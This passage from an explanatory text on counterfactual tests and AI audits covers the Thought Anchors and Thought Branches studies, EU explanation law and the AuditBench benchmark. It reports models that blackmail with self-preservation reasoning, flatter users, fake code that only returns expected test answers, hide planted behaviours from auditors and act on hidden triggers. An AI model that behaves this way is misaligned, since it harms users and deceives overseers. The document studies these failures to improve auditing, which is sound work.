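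### Deleting a sentence from the reasoning

A tester can check such a statement by editing the reasoning instead of the prompt. A model writes each sentence based on the prompt and everything it has written so far, so the tester can stop it at any point, remove the last sentence and have it continue from there many times.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turn this into a measure of a sentence's importance. They generate 100 continuations that keep the sentence S and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes some other sentence T in its place. If T means much the same as S, the comparison is uninformative, so they keep only the continuations in which the meaning differs. They then compare the final answers:

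importance(S) = KL( p(answer | S replaced by a different T) ‖ p(answer | S kept) )

KL divergence measures the difference between probability distributions, and He and colleagues used it in their tests of mechanisms. If the model gets the right answer 80 per cent of the time with the sentence and 50 per cent of the time without it, and there is only one possible wrong answer, the sentence's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If the sentence doesn't change the probabilities, its importance is zero.

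Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model to ten hard maths problems. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer, ranks calculations highest. The two results are compatible because a calculation may be necessary for the answer, but once the model has settled on a plan it will nearly always do the calculation, whichever sentence the tester removes.

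When a tester deletes a sentence from a model's reasoning, its content often returns, because the prompt and the earlier sentences that led to it are still there. Suppose a model has to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Five digits of four bits each would make 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. If a tester deletes the sentence about the leading zero, the model may make the same point later and still answer 19. The deletion then appears to have no effect, even though the answer depended on the deleted point.

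Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resample a sentence repeatedly until its content stops reappearing, and call the number of attempts its resilience. They then calculate the sentence's importance using only continuations that contain nothing similar. For the blackmail scenario, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models. Statements about self-preservation stopped reappearing after one to four attempts, fewer than any other kind of sentence, and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome, an importance of 0.002 is roughly the difference between 50 and 53 per cent. Sentences that planned the blackmail had higher importance.

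This is good evidence that writing "my survival comes first" did little to cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence that concern for survival did little to cause it, because the emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt and the models could respond to them without stating that concern. Macar and colleagues likewise caution that their measures are black-box and that a model's internal representations may not match its text.

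The choice of replacement sentence also affects the result. Testers often write their own, such as a sentence expressing doubt about blackmail, and insert it in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues found that these handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other contexts, changed the rate of blackmail very little, and that the models often ignored or quickly reversed them. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the required meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail disappeared. The inserted sentences were unrealistic and understated the effect of the reasoning, whereas realistic changes to images could conceal which feature a classifier used.

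Resampling can also trace an influence that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, for example that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one they chose reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual, with no decisive step. The word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30 per cent less often when the hint was present. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". Such reasoning might not contain a single false sentence, because the hint affected many small choices about what to recall and when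 to reconsider.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared how important steps look with how important they are. They measure a step's "advantage", the change it makes to the probability that the model will end with the answer it originally gave:

advantage(step) = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from just before it)

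In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake, once about its general set-up and once about the coordinates of a point. Checking the set-up had no effect on the probability, while checking the coordinates uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent, even though the two sentences look equally significant.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to read reasoning by a small Qwen model and identify the steps that had changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Under 2 per cent of steps had done so. Because the measurements contain random error, even a perfect judge could not have scored full marks, so the researchers calculated the highest achievable score. The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of that. Judges trained on the task reached about half the achievable score for reasoning that ended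 in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 per cent for reasoning that ended in a right one.

Du and colleagues also criticise the measure used in *Thought Anchors*. It gives the same importance, 0.22, to a sentence that raises a model's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent and one that lowers it from 50 to 20 per cent, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt. The estimate is also unreliable when a model nearly always writes the same next sentence, because few continuations contain a different one. But Du and colleagues acknowledge that advantage gives zero to a step the answer depends on if the model was certain to write it. Advantage is therefore better for finding when the outcome changed than for finding what the answer depends on, which requires a test that removes the step.

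In a further experiment, Du and colleagues had a small model judge 100 posts like those in the study by Im and colleagues. Without a cue, 58 per cent of its answers contained at least one step that changed the probability. When the prompt included a sentence suggesting a verdict, only 15 per cent did. Du and colleagues suggest that the cue often settles the answer before the reasoning begins. That seems to conflict with the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues observed, but Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt while they resampled, so it influenced every continuation. Their result is consistent with the model deciding in advance, but also with the cue reliably steering its reasoning to the same answer.

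### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A tester could also skip the experiments and ask the language model what would have changed its decision. A clerk at the toy bank could get the same question about the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20. The answer "an income of 200 and savings of 200" is valid, because the bank would approve that application, but it gives the applicant almost no information about the boundary. "An income of 32" is a small change, but the bank would still refuse her. A useful answer must be both valid and minimal, like an income of 40.

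Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models tend to give one of the two bad answers. They asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, and the researchers tried every combination of values. The income task, for example, had 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 cases. This gave them each model's entire decision boundary to compare with the model's own counterfactuals. They tested each counterfactual in a new conversation so that the model's earlier answer could not influence the result.

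| | Asked for any counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers, income task | 97.14% | 36.30% |
| Exactly the smallest valid change, all tasks | 2.89% | 14.9% |

When the prompt didn't specify the size of the change, the models chose changes that were certain to alter the prediction. For example, when OpenAI's o3 was asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46 per cent of cases. When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly chose one too small to cross the decision boundary, as the clerk does with an income of 32.

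Mayne and colleagues tested several explanations for the failure. Unstable predictions were not the cause, since 91.4 per cent of one model's invalid answers stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. The reasoning models could also calculate distances almost perfectly. But in the 30 pieces of a DeepSeek model's reasoning that the researchers read, the model never tried to predict its own response and discussed the boundary as if it belonged to another system. Telling it to predict its own response raised validity only from 21.44 to 23.34 per cent.

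Newer results are more favourable. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models rewrite film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The share of rewrites that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. These tasks are easier than finding an income threshold, because replacing "terrible" with "great" will usually take a review well across the boundary. When models first identified the key evidence and then edited it, their edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but changed the classification less often. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to people while describing the model less accurately.

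Mayne also led *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that models' explanations of their answers help an observer predict what the models will do on related inputs. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the observer's mistakes. This is compatible with the earlier failure because an explanation that names the right feature can improve an observer's guesses without giving the value at which the decision changes.

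A model that can explain its answers isn't necessarily looking inside itself to do so. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour. Each learned from data about itself and, separately, from data about the other. A model with private knowledge of its own workings should have predicted itself better than the other model could after the same training, but the other model did just as well.

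## What may an auditor conclude from counterfactual tests?

An auditor who has finished querying a bank's model has to tell a regulator or a court what the results mean. Suppose the bank's form also records each applicant's sex. Different questions about the model then need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Would the bank have approved this woman if the form had given her sex as male? | One more query |
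| How often does recorded sex change the decision among the bank's applicants? | Paired queries on a random sample |
| Does the bank approve fewer women than men? | Its decisions on real applicants |
| Is there any application for which recorded sex matters? | One example proves it; disproving it takes a test of every application, or knowledge of the program |
| Did the program refuse her over her postcode or her income? | A record of the run, or access to the program |
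| Did the bank have a proper reason for listing those postcodes? | Its documents, staff and lending data |

### Changing one protected attribute

A paired test submits an application twice and changes only a protected attribute, such as sex or race. US discrimination law uses a similar comparison, the "but-for" test, which the Supreme Court described in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If an employer dismisses a man for being attracted to men, but would have kept a woman with the same record who was attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal. An auditor with query access to a model can run this comparison, whereas a court has to imagine it.

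Social scientists have long run similar tests on people. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago under names that sounded either white or black. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more callbacks. Testing one firm's recruiters is harder. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and ask them to judge a set of applications, and that these people could hide their real preferences. An auditor can, by contrast, query a model as often as he likes.

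Suppose an auditor submits 2,000 real applications twice each, once as a man's and once as a woman's. The model approves only the man in 45 pairs and only the woman in 15. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, the recorded sex decided the outcome in those 60 cases. On average, being recorded as male raises the approval rate by only 1.5 percentage points. If the split had been 30 and 30, the average effect would have been zero, but sex would still have decided 60 cases. With a language model, the auditor also needs to repeat the runs and test a comparable rewording that leaves sex unchanged before attributing a changed decision to the edit.

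The but-for test misses some discrimination. If a bank's program refuses all women and everyone with an income below 40, a woman with an income of 30 would still be refused if she were a man, so by this test her sex made no difference. Since 1991, US employment law has partly allowed for such cases. A worker can win by showing that sex was "a motivating factor", though an employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway does not have to pay damages. A paired test on a woman with an income of 60 would show that the bank's program uses sex, but an auditor would have to see the order of the program's checks to know whether it used sex in the poorer woman's case.

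Paired tests also miss discrimination through a proxy, a feature correlated with the protected one. Suppose a bank's model does not use sex but gives lower scores to part-time workers, most of whom are women. Changing an applicant's recorded sex would not change the decision, yet the bank approves 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men. To show this difference with a counterfactual, the auditor would need to know what job each woman would have had as a man. Querying the model cannot reveal that, because it depends on the labour market.

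New York City's Local Law 144 avoids the problem by requiring audits of outcomes. Employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion must have them independently audited every year. For groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity, the auditor reports impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. If the bank's figures came from a hiring tool, the ratio for women would be 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Cen and Alur think that an auditor probably needs only black-box access to measure this, since the law concerns the tool's impact and not its process. The ratio does not show whether part-time work is a fair reason to mark someone down, which is a question about lending or the job.

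### What a clean set of tests rules out

Suppose that 1,000 random applications reveal no fault. If a fault affects a share p of all applications, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound on p, the share of applications the fault affects, is the value at which the chance of n clean tests falls to 5 per cent. For small p, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault affects fewer than about three applications in 1,000. At a bank with 200,000 applicants a year, the fault could still affect up to about 600 of them.

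Random tests can easily miss rarer faults. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 random tests all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Cutting that chance to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 tests. The bound is also much weaker for small groups. If only 20 of the 1,000 applications came from people over 80, the auditor can say only that the fault affects fewer than about 14 per cent of applicants of that age.

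The auditor could choose each query based on earlier answers. Cen and Alur recommend this because it finds more faults at the same false-alarm rate. But if such a search finds no faults, the auditor can't use the 3/n rule, which assumes random tests.

The rule also covers only the population he sampled. Suppose a language model that reads loan letters approves any letter containing a certain odd phrase. Applicants almost never write it, so a random sample of letters would correctly suggest that the fault is very rare, but someone who knew the phrase could still get a loan every time. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list such hidden triggers among the failures that black-box methods do not reliably detect. They add that a finite number of queries can't in general guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

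One exception is a system simple enough to test completely. The toy bank's form allows about 40 billion different applications. At 10,000 queries a second, an auditor could try them all in 46 days and, if the program keeps no memory of earlier applicants, would then know every decision it can make. Adding a postcode field with 500 possible values and an age field with 80 would increase the time to about 5,000 years.

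An auditor who knows something about the program can skip most of those queries. If he can read the weighted-sum program, he can see that more income or more savings never lowers the score. A single approval at an income of 40 and savings of 20 then shows that the program approves everyone with at least that much of both.

### Who has to prove what?

An audit's verdict also depends on whether the auditor presumes that the bank complies. Suppose the rules allow a fault in at most one application in 1,000. If he presumes that it complies, ten tests without a fault give him no reason to reject that presumption, and the bank passes. If he presumes that it doesn't, the bank needs about 3,000 random tests without a fault for him to reject that presumption at the 95 per cent level.

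Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law. They criticise Local Law 144 for requiring enough data for a "statistically significant" audit without saying what the auditor should presume. A significance test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. A company that benefits from a presumption of compliance therefore has a reason to hand over as little data as the rules allow.

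An auditor who runs more tests is more likely to get a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a fair model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits have the same problem, particularly when nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. It argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more.

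In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used.

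The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term.

At the toy bank, the two demands are nearly the same. An applicant who learns that an income of 40 or savings of 40 would have been enough knows which data counted and roughly how much, and she has little reason to care which arithmetic the computer used.

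A counterfactual explanation can be true and still mislead an applicant about which of her data a bank used. Suppose a bank checks postcodes and incomes, and an applicant would fail both checks. She learns that she would have got the loan with a different postcode and a higher income, and naturally concludes that the bank used both facts. If the program rejected her for her postcode without checking her income, she is wrong. The Court said she must be able to understand which of her data was used.

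A narrower reading of "actually applied" would bring the two demands closer together. Dun & Bradstreet had described one result to CK while the operator acted on another, and the Court said that the company must explain how it reached the actual one. On this reading, the phrase forbids explaining a substitute for the real system, so a counterfactual obtained from the real system would pass. But the Court also referred to a right to an explanation of how the "mechanism involved" functions, and it said only that the Austrian court *could* accept counterfactual information. The safest conclusion is that counterfactuals are an acceptable form of explanation and will sometimes be enough.

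Günther and colleagues doubt that a single counterfactual would satisfy European law. It reveals so little about a complex model's other decisions that they find it hard to imagine current methods for explaining single decisions being appropriate under the EU's AI Act. That objection matters greatly to an auditor, but the Court was mainly concerned that CK should be able to contest one decision. A single counterfactual can be enough for that, for example if it reveals that the company had her address wrong. Still, the Court referred to the *extent* to which a variation would matter, which suggests a range of values, as on an explanation card, more than a single nearest point.

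CK could not have checked a counterfactual herself, because she had no way to query the scoring system. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to give her the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could test the company's account. The Court of Justice required less, ruling that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law could not deny access in every case involving a trade secret. An applicant might therefore receive only a counterfactual, while an authority with access to the program checks whether it is true.

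### Article 86

The privacy law's right to an explanation concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, but in many banks an officer decides after seeing a model's score. The EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. *Article 86* of the Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the "high-risk" uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

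A counterfactual for the model does not describe the model's role in the decision. Suppose the model would have recommended approval at an income of 40, but the officer refuses everyone in the applicant's trade whatever the model recommends. The counterfactual is true of the model, but an income of 40 would not have got the applicant approved. To explain the model's role, the bank has to say what the officer did with the model's recommendation.

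Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives this as the Act's general date of application. The date is less clear-cut than it looks because in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. But those rules are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not mentioned in the amendment. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the amendment does not change the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address.

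However, the postponed part includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 covers none of its systems until December 2027. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A refused applicant may therefore find the right hard to use for another year, or longer if the bank keeps its old model.

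### How much access does an auditor need?

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a system cannot audit it rigorously. Besides the problem of coverage, they say, the auditor can't study the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. A system may also pass simple tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Because the auditor learns little about the causes of a fault, the developer may have no better remedy than training the model on the failed examples, which can leave the cause in place.

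Casper and colleagues' best example is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users by giving different answers to those who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. Queries can only supply examples of the chatbot's answers, but an auditor with white-box access can train a classifier to infer a user's politics from its internal activations. If the classifier fails, they argue, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers to users' politics. The argument is sound, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed. Nor would a successful classifier prove that the chatbot panders, since its activations can encode a user's politics without changing its answers to suit them.

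Casper and colleagues also say that many counterfactual methods fail to identify causes reliably. This is a fair criticism of methods that report one convenient counterfactual as the explanation, but it does not apply to a controlled pair of queries, which shows that a feature affected the model's decision in that case.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. None of a model's training data, training procedure or untrained design determines how the finished model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. Facebook, for example, once gave emotional reactions five times the weight of "likes" when it ranked posts, and later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Inspecting the procedure might have prompted questions earlier, but an auditor could learn what people would see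 only by observing the running system. Querying a model is like crash-testing a car, in that the auditor can use the same test on different designs and the maker doesn't have to reveal its secrets.

Cen and Alur add that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the tested system is the one in use and responds to auditors as it does to everyone else. A developer can build a model that looks acceptable under such tests and behaves differently elsewhere. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as work still to do.

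The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more than query access, and an auditor with white-box access can still run queries. Cen and Alur accept that queries aren't always enough, because queries reveal nothing about developers' intentions and may not show how to fix a fault. They mainly object to audits that inspect documents and data but never test the finished model.

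The main practical objection to giving auditors wider access is that secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. The Court of Justice takes a similar approach to trade secrets, letting the authority see what the applicant can't.

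### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Until recently there was little systematic evidence on which kind of access helps auditors most. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights. The behaviours included always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

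The auditor was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling | 51.6% |
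| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. A second AI model supplied many varied prompts for each tool. Without that help, all three did about as well as ordinary chat, because the agent used them too rarely or too cautiously. Honesty steering, a white-box tool, added a pattern to the model's activations meant to make it more truthful. But it often made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

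Other white-box tools did better, though none matched the best black-box ones. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9 per cent success, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models given the stronger training, the white-box tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

These results support Cen and Alur on one point, since an auditor who can't see inside a model can still discover a great deal. They are weaker evidence against white-box access. The agent had only certain tools for reading activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. The successful black-box tools also need more than a normal user's access. A chatbot's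 customers can't usually make it continue raw text or write the user's side of the conversation, so an auditor would have to ask the developer for that access.

The success rates are more useful for judging what an auditor may conclude from finding nothing. Suppose that half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and that an audit finds it 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is still 0.42 / 1.42, or about 30 per cent. With ordinary chat, it is about 39 per cent. The hardest models were those trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. Success on these averaged 22.2 per cent across tools, which would make the chance about 44 per cent. Real audits do raise false alarms. With ten guesses, as many as nine can be wrong even when the audit succeeds, and nobody could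 identify the wrong ones without the answer key that the benchmark supplied.

Repeating the same audit may help less than changing the method. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 investigations with chat alone. A white-box tool that breaks activations into recognisable features raised that to eight by pointing the agent towards AI policy. Two black-box tools raised it to 15.

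### Finding a behaviour and explaining it

An investigation in AuditBench succeeded if the agent named the planted behaviour. The agent did not have to say which parts of the network produced it, what in the training caused it, or how to remove it. A description of a model's behaviour can be correct and complete without answering any of these questions.

White-box evidence doesn't automatically explain a model's behaviour. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. The feature-reading tool showed activity related to the format of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Black-box evidence was also misread. Another model became increasingly excitable during a conversation, and although the agent had summaries that described this directly,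 it thought the model was trying to please.

When the model that praised Anthropic's researchers had to write users' messages, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different AI companies. An auditor could confirm the result by submitting the same draft paper twice, once as an Anthropic researcher and once as someone at another company. If only the Anthropic researcher receives praise without criticism, the auditor can conclude that the stated employer affects the model's response.

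The auditor still might not know why the employer matters. The model might respond to the name "Anthropic", or it might favour anyone it identifies as able to retrain it. Another pair of queries, with a user who claims to work for Nexus Research, the fictional company that the model is told created it, could help to separate these explanations because they predict different answers. To tell the developer which training examples taught the model this habit, or which weights to change, the auditor would need the training records and the weights.
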